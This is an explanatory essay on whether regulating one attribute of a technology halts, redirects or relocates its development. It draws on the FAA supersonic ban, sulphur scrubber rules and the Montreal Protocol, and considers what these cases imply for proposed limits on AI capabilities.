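# Can restricting one attribute of a technology redirect it rather than halt it?

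## The question and the terms it needs

Governments often restrict one feature of a technology and leave the rest legal. They cap aircraft noise, limit where nuclear plants can be built, or ban one technique for altering crops. Makers can respond by giving up, changing the design, or moving the work to a country without the rule. Which response they choose, and why, now matters for artificial intelligence too, because several current proposals would restrict only certain capabilities or features of AI systems.

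The feature a law restricts can differ from the harm it is meant to prevent. In March 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil flight above the speed of sound over the United States to prevent sonic booms, the thunder-like cracks that people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft passes. The agency explained in the Federal Register that it limited speed because pilots could read their speed from an instrument but could not sense the boom below them. It did not want to end supersonic aviation, and quoted a presidential address: "The answer is not to abandon growth, but to redirect it."

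### Attributes, proxies and trajectories

An *attribute* is one measurable or definable feature of a technology, such as its loudness, its location, the technique that produces it or the degree to which it acts without a human operator. An *attribute limit* is a rule that bans or caps one attribute and leaves the rest of the technology legal. Such limits usually address an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the maker and the buyer. For example, an airline and its passengers benefit from the speed of a supersonic aircraft while the people under its path hear the boom, so nobody in the transaction has much reason to pay for a quieter design.

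When regulators cannot measure an externality directly, they may regulate a *proxy*, a feature that is easy to measure and stands in for the harm, as speed stood in for the boom. A rule based on a proxy can forbid a product that does little harm, as a speed limit forbids a fast, quiet aircraft, or miss one that does the harm without having the feature. A *performance standard* avoids both errors by setting the permitted level of harm and letting the maker decide how to meet it. For example, the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the speed ban with a limit on the boom's pressure at the surface.

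The new proposal depends on a change in engineering. An attribute is *separable* when makers can reduce it without giving up much of what users value. In 1973 nobody could reliably fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, but the FAA now considers this practical. Separability can therefore change over time, and a judgment about it can become outdated while the rule is still in force.

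Whether engineers learn to separate an attribute depends partly on what they are already trying to improve. A *trajectory* is the direction in which engineers keep improving a technology over successive generations. The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) used the word this way in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, linking it to the idea of a technological paradigm, which he modelled on Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe a paradigm as the outlook that professionals in a field share about which problems are worth solving, what users want and which methods look promising. Engineers who share a paradigm push their designs in much the same direction for long periods, even when they work for rival firms. In aviation, the trade-offs between horsepower, take-off weight, cruise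 speed, wing loading and range have improved along two distinct trajectories, one civil and one military. In microelectronics, chip density, speed and cost per bit have moved together along another trajectory.

A trajectory narrows the search for new designs without ending variety. Producers go on trying different trade-offs, and the market selects among them slowly and imperfectly, so a rule can often favour a variant that already exists. Dosi also held that economic and institutional forces influence which paradigm takes hold. But the STEPS Centre, a British research centre, notes in its summary of his 1982 article that he could offer no model to predict or engineer the result. The theory leaves room for a regulator to change a technology's direction but provides no way to predict when the attempt will work.

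### What can follow a limit

Development has *halted* when work on the restricted function stops or nearly stops everywhere that matters. New patents become rare, field trials end and output falls towards zero, with no offsetting rise in other countries. Development has been *redirected* when it continues in a form that has less of the restricted attribute. Total output may hold steady while new patents cover quieter engines, say, and each generation of products measures lower on the attribute than the last. Development has *moved abroad* when it continues with the attribute intact in places the rule does not reach. Trials and output of the same design then fall at home and rise elsewhere, often with the same companies behind them.

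A fourth outcome is that makers comply on paper while the harm continues, which official figures tend to record as success. Makers may do this by *designing to the threshold*, or changing a product just enough to fall outside a rule's numerical limit. For example, if a rule meant to reduce noise banned motors above 100 kilowatts, a manufacturer could build a machine with two motors of 99. Loose exemptions can have the same effect. The FAA's draft of the speed ban would have let the agency authorise flights "necessary for aircraft development", but it struck those words after commenters objected that they could cover almost any flight a developer wanted. Distinguishing compliance on paper from real redirection requires measuring the harm as well as the attribute.

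One rule can also produce several outcomes at once. The 1973 ban prevented routine civil supersonic flight over the United States. It did not apply to military aircraft, which lay outside the statute the FAA relied on, and it could not govern foreign airlines over the high seas. Someone studying domestic air routes would conclude that the ban halted supersonic flight, while someone studying fighter aircraft would find no effect. A rule's effect on a technology can therefore be stated definitely only for a particular place, function and period.

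### Would it have stalled anyway?

A technology that stalled after a rule might have stalled without it. This counterfactual problem affects nearly every historical case. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the speed ban, but the ban may still have contributed. The FAA had published its proposal in April 1970, so anyone planning to fly such an aircraft across the country could already expect the ban. Dates help to rule out some explanations if we count from when people first expected the rule rather than from when it took legal effect.

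Comparison with a similar unrestricted region gives stronger evidence. Suppose field trials of a product fall from 100 a year to 20 in a country that restricts it, and from 100 to 60 in a similar country that does not. The general decline accounts for 40 of the lost trials, and the rule for at most the other 40. But this calculation overstates the rule's effect if companies moved trials because of it. If 20 of the 60 trials in the unrestricted country were moved there for that reason, both countries would have had 40 without the rule. The rule then shifted 20 trials from the first country to the second and left the world total unchanged. The simple comparison would double the local effect and miss that there was no global one. A good study therefore has to track where firms move their trials as well as count them.

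A third check is to compare the restricted version of a product with an exempt one. If the two have similar costs and customers and only the restricted version declines, the rule is the likely cause. Military jets are a poor comparison for airliners because military buyers will accept costs for speed that no airline would.

### Can governments steer technology at all?

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) catalogues technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Some of the delays were unplanned. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, the United States,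 Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield at Hiroshima, was never built.

Maas thinks that such a list undercounts cases of restraint. Machines that were never built get less attention than the weapons that remain when arms control fails, and later readers tend to assume that a government dropped a project because it could never have worked.

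It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see restraint whenever people considered a technology but did not build it. Some of these cases probably failed for ordinary technical reasons. Electric cars are the most doubtful case. Maas attributes their decline in the early twentieth century to taste: buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time stored little energy for their weight, and short range is itself a reason not to tour in an electric car. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the short range and the absence of a hand crank helped to give electric cars their image, and that image may have discouraged investment in batteries. Still, the burden of proof should fall on the cultural explanation. Maas accepts that in some cases people stopped because a technology seemed unworkable or too expensive.

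The catalogue supports the limited conclusion that competitive pressure does not guarantee that a technology will appear. Most of its entries concern whole technologies, and many were state projects that a single government could cancel, so it offers little evidence on whether makers of a commercial product would willingly keep making it without one of its attributes. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, such as a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way.

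AI Impacts, a research group, has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others (externalities). *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of the group's case studies, by Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). Social norms were a major reason all three were held back, especially where enforceable rules backed the norms. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists largely prevented even research on it. The norm was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate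 journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The same analysis describes a slower mechanism, lost deployment. Unit costs usually fall as cumulative production grows, a pattern called a *learning curve*. If the first unit costs *C*, the *n*th costs about *C* × *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by the same fraction, about 20 per cent when *b* is 0.32. A rule that keeps a product off the market prevents these reductions, and AI Impacts believes that this happened to nuclear power from around 1970. The product then looks expensive and unproven, which reduces deployment further.

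The group's largest doubt about its own argument is whether anyone in these cases could have captured the value at stake. Many of the benefits of nuclear power, for example, come as cleaner air for everybody, so some of the "temptations" may have been small for the companies concerned. The group is also unsure whether losing deployment would slow dangerous AI, since a developer might greatly improve a system without selling it.

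Besides stopping a technology, a government might try to change when it develops relative to others. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose doing this so that technologies that reduce a risk arrive before, or grow faster than, those that increase it. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and use climate policy, which favours low-emission energy over fossil fuels, as their model. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk. A limit on one attribute can serve this strategy by holding back the variants with the harmful feature while safer ones improve. This works only if officials can foresee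 which variants are harmful and can affect the timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that both are sometimes possible.

An opposing view holds that valuable technologies will arrive regardless. The mildest version is Bostrom's own technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. The conjecture doesn't specify the order or the dates, so one can accept it and still favour differential development. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, goes further. In its essay "The future of AI is already written", it argues that there is no real choice between AI agents that take over whole jobs and AI tools that do less. Luke Drago rejects this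 as determinism in *Technocalvinism* and maintains that people can still achieve differential development.

This dispute is about the direction of technology, so the history of attribute limits is more relevant to it than a list of cancelled weapons. If Mechanize is right, limiting a valuable attribute should mostly cause a short delay or send the work abroad. If Sandbrink and colleagues are right, the safer variant should in some cases have taken the lead and kept it.

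Another position is that governments can stop a technology and should do so narrowly. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists medicines, housing and nuclear power among the American industries that regulation has slowed, too much in their view. They want a ban on research towards more capable AI that would leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars in use. Their examples are good evidence that rules can slow an industry, but weaker evidence that a government can stop one line of development while letting neighbouring ones continue, and the proposed ban needs both.

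### How developers make an AI model

Proposals to limit AI refer to particular stages and quantities in its production. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the developer's computers gradually adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The exponential of the loss is the model's *perplexity*. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all this training.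 Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further, without the original developer.

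## How a limit on one attribute changes what gets built

When a government restricts an attribute, a developer whose product has it can remove the attribute, serve the same customers with a substitute, move the work to a country without the rule, or quit. A developer interested only in profit will choose the most profitable of these, and differences in which option that is largely explain why similar rules have had such different results.

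### The developer's choice

In a hypothetical example, a project is worth 100 to a firm before any rule exists. Removing the restricted attribute would cost 30 in engineering work and lost revenue, so the legal version would be worth 70. A substitute would be worth 60, making the original product abroad would be worth 50, and quitting would be worth nothing. The firm therefore removes the attribute.

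If removal costs 120 instead, the legal version loses 20 and the firm switches to the substitute. If no substitute exists, it moves abroad. If other countries then copy the rule, the firm has fewer places to sell, and it quits once moving would lose money.

| Situation | Remove | Switch | Move | Quit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal costs 30 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0 | Remove |
| Removal costs 120 | −20 | 60 | 50 | 0 | Switch |
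| The same, with no substitute | −20 | none | 50 | 0 | Move |
| The same, and other markets copy the rule | −20 | none | −10 | 0 | Quit |

If *V* is the value of the unrestricted project, *c* the cost of removing the attribute, *S* the value of the substitute and *M* the value of moving, the firm gets the largest of *V* − *c*, *S*, *M* and 0. A separable attribute has a small *c*, but the outcome also depends on *S* and *M*. If the unrestricted project is worth 100, a firm with no substitute and nowhere to go will pay up to 100 to remove the attribute, while a firm with a substitute worth 60 will pay at most 40.

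Removing the restricted attribute and substituting another design both count as redirection, although substitution ends work on the original design. One firm quitting does not by itself halt a technology, because a rival that can remove the attribute at lower cost may take over its customers.

The example treats the removal cost as fixed, but a firm can spend money on research to lower it. Suppose removal costs 120 today and a research programme would cut that to 30, making the legal version worth 70 before the cost of the research. A firm with a substitute worth 60 would spend at most 10 on the programme. A firm whose best alternative is to move abroad, at 50, would spend up to 20, and one that could otherwise only quit would spend up to 70. Removing the other options therefore raises the amount firms will spend on research, but it also means the product disappears if the research fails.

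Real firms can also lobby against the rule or break it. *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a blog post about the legal scholar's work, discusses inventions that firms make to exploit a rule's loopholes, such as by designing to the threshold. Burk thinks that these inventions can waste resources but that some prove useful, so regulators might leave loopholes on purpose. For this to work, innovating has to be the cheapest response, followed by literal compliance, then lobbying, then non-compliance. A regulator would need to know a good deal about firms' costs to get that order right.

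### Where the research effort goes

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This theory is called *induced innovation*. A legal limit on an attribute has the same effect as a price rise, because makers lose sales if their products have too much of the attribute.

Hicks's idea explains why research might turn towards removing an attribute, but not why it so often continues in its old direction. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) identified two opposing effects. Inventors earn more by improving things that are scarce and expensive (the price effect) or that have many users (the market-size effect). Which effect is stronger depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, or how readily users swap one thing for another when relative prices change.

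Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, set out the formulas for a choice between a "clean" technology and a "dirty" one, such as solar and coal power. The clean technology can equally stand for any variant without a restricted attribute. Researchers compare the profit they expect from improving each:

clean profit / dirty profit = (*η*<sub>c</sub>/*η*<sub>d</sub>) × (*p*<sub>c</sub>/*p*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>1/*β*</sup> × (*L*<sub>c</sub>/*L*<sub>d</sub>) × (*A*<sub>c</sub>/*A*<sub>d</sub>)

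Here *η* is the chance that a research project succeeds, *p* is the price of the product and *β* is labour's share in making it. *L* is the number of workers each sector employs, which measures the size of the market. *A* is the sector's existing productivity, which matters because new inventions build on old ones. Researchers work on the clean technology if the ratio is above one and on the dirty technology if it is below one.

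Prices and employment themselves depend on productivity. When Dechezleprêtre and Hémous work this through, the ratio becomes roughly

(*η*<sub>c</sub>/*η*<sub>d</sub>) × (*A*<sub>c</sub>/*A*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>*σ*−1</sup>, with *σ* = 1 + *β*(*ε* − 1),

where *ε* is the elasticity of substitution. (The full version has a further term for progress during the current period, which drops out when *σ* is 2.) For example, let *β* be 0.5 and *ε* be 3, so that *σ* is 2. Let research be equally easy in both sectors, and let the clean technology be half as productive as the dirty one. Clean products then cost about 1.41 times as much, and this price effect doubles the reward for improving them. But the clean sector employs half as many workers, which halves the reward, and its lower productivity halves it again. The ratio is 0.5, so all the researchers work on the dirty technology.

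Their work improves the dirty technology further. If it improves by 10 per cent a year, the ratio falls to 0.45 after one year and to 0.19 after ten. This is *path dependence*, in which a technology that is ahead attracts the research that keeps it ahead.

A government can break the pattern. In this model, a tax at rate *τ* on the dirty product multiplies the ratio by (1 + *τ*)<sup>*ε*</sup>. A 26 per cent tax would raise the ratio to one at the start, but after ten years of delay the tax would have to be 73 per cent. An attribute limit works more directly, by closing part of the dirty product's market. If prices and productivity stayed the same, it would have to close half of that market to raise the starting ratio to one. A rule in one small country can therefore change what people there buy without much effect on what the world's engineers work on.

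Once the clean technology has overtaken the dirty one, the same path dependence works in its favour. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous conclude that a temporary policy can be enough if the two are close substitutes. For "grey" innovation, their term for making the dirty technology less polluting, they find that emissions keep falling only with a permanent subsidy, which slows economic growth somewhat. A coal plant's fuel-saving parts and its other parts are useful only in combination, so without a subsidy researchers divide their effort between the two. If this carries over to other attributes, a regulator can eventually relax a limit that has moved makers to a different technology, but has to keep up the pressure where makers have only reduced the attribute in the old one.

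The car industry provides some of the best evidence. Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and three colleagues compared car makers that sold in different countries and so faced different changes in fuel prices. A 10 per cent higher fuel price led to about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines and about 5 per cent fewer on combustion engines. "Grey" patents, which make combustion engines more efficient, rose by about 3 per cent. Firms that already had more clean patents were also more likely to file new ones, as path dependence would predict. But many patented inventions never reach a product, so these figures describe the direction of research better than they describe the cars on the road.

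Theorists disagree about what happens when only some countries act. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, finds that regulation in the richer "North" alone may be enough to avert an environmental disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. In other models reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a carbon tax in the North shifts some dirty production to the South, where the larger market then attracts more dirty research. One of these models suggests that the North would do better to subsidise clean technology in the affected industry, because it could then export the clean product and, if knowledge spreads easily, draw Southern inventors into clean research.

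### Learning curves and lost deployment

A limit on where or how people may use a product can stop its development even if research remains legal, because lower sales mean less production, and costs fall as production accumulates. If the cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, a product costs 11 per cent of its starting price after ten doublings, but still 51 per cent after three.

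Suppose that the first unit of a new product costs 100 to make and that an established rival sells for 40. The new product's cost falls to 40 at about the seventeenth unit. If its maker charges 40 from the start, it will have lost about 250 by then and will recover the loss at around the fiftieth unit. A patient investor might accept that. Now suppose that a rule confines the product to a niche that needs only eight units, or three doublings. The maker loses about 215 on those eight and has no later sales to recover the loss. Anyone who foresees this will not build the first unit. A speed limit over land, for instance, would deprive supersonic aircraft of the business-jet market, which might have been their first. A later repeal does not undo the damage at once, because the product returns to the market at the cost of its eighth unit, 51 per cent of the first, while its rivals may have gone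 on improving.

How far this argument applies depends on whether the technology has a steep learning curve. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price of solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt over more than four decades, or about 20 per cent for each doubling of capacity. Most technologies do not follow such a curve. The prices of bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, for example, have not kept falling at a steady rate as output grew.

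It is also hard to tell whether production lowers costs or low costs raise production. The Second World War offers a test, because governments bought weapons for reasons unrelated to falling prices. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that weapon costs fell faster as orders surged and more slowly once the war ended. This supports the view that production lowers costs, at least for mass-produced goods. A restricted product can also become cheaper through production for other markets, such as the military or an unregulated country, so a limit on deployment is most likely to stop development when it covers nearly all of the early market.

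### Prescribing the equipment or rewarding the result

Reviews of regulation and innovation reach no general conclusion for or against rules. Stewart's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* concludes that the effect depends largely on a rule's breadth and type, and CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) also concludes that it depends on design and circumstances. One important design choice is whether to use a performance standard or a *design rule*, which prescribes the equipment or method.

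American coal plants have been subject to both a prescriptive rule on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and a much more flexible one. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, most new plants had to install a scrubber, a device that strips the gas from the exhaust, and remove 90 per cent of it. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70 per cent. Burning low-sulphur coal would often have cut emissions more cheaply, but Congress deliberately ruled it out as a substitute for scrubbers, partly to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal.

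The 1990 amendments repealed the scrubber requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and a plant could sell any permits it did not use.

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) studied what scrubber patents achieved under each system, using patent records and data on 180 scrubbers that plants installed between 1973 and 1997. For each year he added up past patents, giving less weight to very new ones, which had not yet spread, and to old ones, which were becoming obsolete. He then tested whether a larger stock of patents went with scrubbers that removed more of the gas or cost less to run.

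Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely increased the share of gas they removed. An average patent reduced a scrubber's yearly operating cost by about $4,000 after four years, and inventors obtained some 70 patents a year. Patents from the 1990s lowered operating costs and also made scrubbers remove more gas. An average one raised the share removed by 0.024 percentage points after four years, about 80 times as much as an average earlier patent, so a year's worth of patents added about 1.6 points.

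The scrubbers that plants bought show the same pattern. Under the 1977 rules, 44 per cent of scrubbers removed exactly 90 per cent of the gas and only 17 per cent removed more. Nearly all the others, which removed less, were at plants with the looser requirement. In the 1990s, 73 per cent of new scrubbers removed at least 95 per cent. According to Popp, a plant gained nothing by exceeding the old requirement and saved money by buying a cheaper scrubber, whereas under the permit system every extra ton it removed left it with another permit to sell.

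Popp checked whether the older patents contained cleaner designs that nobody had a reason to install until 1990. Even when he changed the weights so that patents from the late 1970s would have their greatest effect in the mid-1990s, they had almost none.

The study compares a fixed 90 per cent scrubbing rule with a price on every ton, so it is only indirect evidence about design rules and performance standards. A performance standard with a fixed limit would have let plants choose low-sulphur coal, but it would have given them no more reason to go beyond the limit than the 1977 rule did. Scrubbers seem to have become cleaner because the price kept rewarding further cuts.

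The freer system also produced less scrubber research overall. Patenting peaked before 1990 and did not recover. Permits sold for around $100 a ton, far below the $250–350 that forecasters expected, and railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Switching fuels accounted for about 55 per cent of the emission cuts in 1995. This was a good result for reducing sulphur dioxide, but it may have been less useful to a government that wanted better scrubbers to meet stricter limits later.

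### The ozone agreements

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that industry used for cooling, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978, and manufacturers could switch to pumps and roll-ons at little cost. Harder uses such as refrigeration needed new chemicals. Some manufacturers began looking for them in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation.

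The 1987 Montreal Protocol changed their expectations. Its members agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998, to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to consider banning trade in goods made with them. The trade measures made moving production abroad much less attractive. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) estimates how much innovation the agreements caused. Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each of the 14 molecules experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She did the same for hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer. As a comparison group, she chose the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed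 the trend most similar to that of the 14 molecules before 1987.

Her first method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Before the protocol, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. The protocol added about 21 a year, an increase of almost 400 per cent. The number of articles rose by 576 per cent, from about two a year. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, two years after the agreement, and continued to grow.

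But 40 per cent of the patents named more than one substitute, and this method counts them once for each. Dugoua therefore repeated the analysis with all 14 molecules combined, so that each patent counted once. She compared them with a *synthetic control*, a mixture of the pollutants weighted to match their earlier record as closely as possible. On these more cautious estimates, patents rose by about 135 per cent and articles by 177 per cent. The estimates measure the effect of the whole ozone regime, including the later amendments and the national laws that put it into force.

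This is the best-measured case of redirection among the technologies considered here, because it has a dated rule, a comparison group and a count of the research. Production and use of CFCs also fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade, which is consistent with redirection. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, although established firms still filed 57 per cent of the patents.

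Public alarm about the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, might have produced the same increase without a treaty. Dugoua tested this by looking separately at six substitutes used only in industry, for purposes such as large chillers and precision cleaning, where shoppers never see them. Patents on nearly all of them also rose sharply.

Other scholars doubt that the protocol deserves so much credit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, as Dugoua reports, that American manufacturers had already started moving to safe alternatives and that the agreement largely served their interests. The economist Geoffrey Heal and others hold that substitutes already existed or that industry had made a breakthrough. In Scott Barrett's game-theoretic model, each country bears the full cost of its own cuts while the benefits go to everyone, so large agreements hold only when cuts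 are cheap, which is also when countries would have made most of them anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler make a similar point about the United States, where a 1987 government analysis found that the benefits far exceeded the costs to industry.

Monthly patent counts rose gradually after September 1987, with no early spike, which Dugoua takes as evidence that firms had not been hiding a breakthrough. Firms with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, since a competitor might get there first. However, the two largest American patentees, DuPont and Allied, filed some influential patents within weeks of the treaty, so they probably had a head start on particular techniques.

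The dispute is largely about what counts as an available substitute. Chemists had known for decades that the best candidates would be molecules similar to CFCs but with fewer chlorine atoms, and patents on such compounds went back to the 1930s. Industry was already making one of them, HCFC-22, on a large scale. But firms lacked cheap large-scale production, equipment that would work with the new chemicals, and knowledge of their toxicity. The critics are right that chemists already knew where to look. That probably made the protocol more effective, and a similar treaty might have achieved much less where researchers had no idea what a replacement would look like.

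I think the contrast between sprays and refrigerators is harder for the critics to explain. Spray cans did have a cheap substitute, and regulation in the 1970s caused no visible increase in patents on the 14 molecules. Patents increased only when a binding rule covered uses without a cheap substitute, such as refrigerators.

Dugoua also replies to Barrett's model, in which the cost of cutting pollution is constant. If early cuts lead firms to find cheaper methods, a modest agreement can make a stricter one affordable a few years later. On this account, a complete ban was not feasible in 1987, and the research that followed the 50 per cent target helped to make it feasible by 1990.

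### Substitutes with harms of their own

CFCs were themselves a safer substitute, which manufacturers introduced in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants.

The replacements for CFCs repeated the pattern. The first group, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone, so the 1992 amendment put them on a phase-out schedule as well. The second group, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and fridges, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades.

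The switch to HFCs was still an improvement. CFC-12, which HFC-134a often replaced, destroys ozone and warms the climate several times more per kilogram. But demand for cooling kept growing, so even a less harmful gas would eventually have caused substantial warming.

A limit on one attribute leaves the others unrestricted. Firms looked for the cheapest chemicals that behaved like CFCs and met the ozone rule, which gave them no reason to prefer a gas that trapped less heat. Screening substitutes in advance can help, but only against the harms that reviewers decide to count. The US Environmental Protection Agency required firms to get approval for each replacement in each use, and its list eventually covered about a thousand applications, but the agency still approved HFCs.

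A substitute can also do harm by drawing research away from something better. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study of the American shale gas boom, which made natural gas cheap enough to displace coal. Emissions fell at first because gas is much cleaner. But a larger market for fossil-fuel power plants made improvements to them more profitable, and from 2011 green patents in electricity generation fell substantially relative to fossil-fuel patents. The study's model predicts that the boom will eventually raise emissions by shifting research in this way. The study proposes a larger subsidy for clean research while gas is cheap.

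## Noise: a speed limit for supersonic aircraft and a loudness limit for ordinary jets

In the United States, the 1973 rule bans supersonic flight by civil aircraft. For ordinary jets, rules since 1969 have capped how loud a new design may be around an airport and let manufacturers decide how to meet the cap. Ordinary jets grew quieter and airlines kept buying them, while no new supersonic airliner has entered service since the 1970s. The speed limit may have helped stop one technology while the loudness limit redirected the other, but differences in the physics and economics of the two kinds of aircraft explain much of the gap.

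### How a sonic boom forms

A flying aircraft pushes air aside, and the disturbance spreads in ripples at the speed of sound. When the aircraft flies slower than sound, each new ripple stays inside the one before, but a faster aircraft outruns its ripples, which pile up into a cone behind it like the wake of a fast boat. Where the cone meets the ground, ripples from many moments arrive at once, and the air pressure jumps.

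*Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, describes how the pressure waves from a supersonic aircraft change on their way to the ground. The nose, wings and tail each create zones of raised or lowered pressure. The high-pressure zones travel slightly faster and gather at the front, while the low-pressure zones gather at the back. By the time the waves reach the ground, usually only two sharp jumps in pressure remain. With Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, the whole event lasted about half a second. People all along the flight path hear it, not only those below the point where the aircraft first passes the speed of sound.

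Flying higher weakens a sonic boom less than it weakens ordinary sound. The boom's pressure falls with the three-quarter power of distance, so doubling the altitude leaves 59 per cent of it, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary sound. Flying higher also widens the strip of ground where the boom is heard, by about a mile for every 1,000 feet. An aircraft at 50,000 feet affects a strip some 50 miles wide, so a 2,500-mile flight from coast to coast would expose about 125,000 square miles to the boom.

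A heavier aircraft makes a much stronger sonic boom because it needs more lift and displaces more air. Above about Mach 1.3 (1.3 times the local speed of sound), flying faster barely strengthens the boom. A speed limit therefore separates aircraft that make a boom from those that do not, but it treats a ten-seat jet and a 300-seat airliner alike.

### The tests over Oklahoma City

In the early 1960s the American government was paying for the development of a supersonic airliner and wanted to know whether people would tolerate its sonic booms. To find out, it flew military jets at supersonic speed over several cities, including St Louis and Chicago. The best-known test was in 1964 over Oklahoma City, where residents heard up to eight booms a day for six months. The peak *overpressure*, the rise above normal air pressure, reached 2 pounds per square foot, close to what engineers expected from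 the airliner.

Opposition grew until the government ended the tests early. The official summary nevertheless stated that an "overwhelming majority" of residents felt they could learn to live with the booms, although about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not.

The booms did little physical harm. According to Dourado and Hammond, overpressures above 2 pounds per square foot may crack an occasional window but do not damage structurally sound buildings. In one military experiment, a fighter flew 100 feet above a group of researchers and exposed them to 144 pounds per square foot without injuring them. The externality was annoyance, which is harder to measure than broken glass and depends on how often the noise comes and whether people are asleep. The tests showed that many people objected to eight loud booms a day, but they did not identify a level that nearly everyone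 would accept.

### Why the rule named a speed

Manufacturers asked for permission to make "acceptable" booms. The agency replied in the Federal Register that none of their comments gave evidence for a particular acceptable pressure, or showed that pressure was the right measure of annoyance or that anyone could control it. By contrast, pilots could read their speed, as the first section explained.

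One commenter asked about booms that instruments could detect but people could not hear. The agency decided to protect the public from any "measurable" overpressure, because a flight that was inaudible in some atmospheric conditions might be audible in others, and nobody could yet predict when. The agency also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. When commenters proposed using regular airline routes as experimental boom corridors, it refused because it thought the public should not bear the risk of the experiment.

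The rule let an operator apply to fly supersonically in a designated test area, or outside one if it could show that no measurable boom would reach the ground in any foreseeable conditions. A softer boom did not qualify if it could still be measured on the ground. A designer who cut the overpressure from 2 pounds per square foot to half a pound therefore gained nothing commercially, much as a coal plant gained nothing by exceeding the 90 per cent scrubbing rule of 1977.

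The FAA counts only four authorisations under the exemption to date: for the SpaceShipOne rocket plane in 2003, a Gulfstream business jet in 2010, the start-up Boom Supersonic's XB-1 demonstrator in 2024 and a drone by the company Hermeus in 2026. An application costs the operator about $111,000, which is trivial next to the cost of developing an aircraft, so the paperwork probably did not deter firms. More likely, they had no commercial reason to run the tests.

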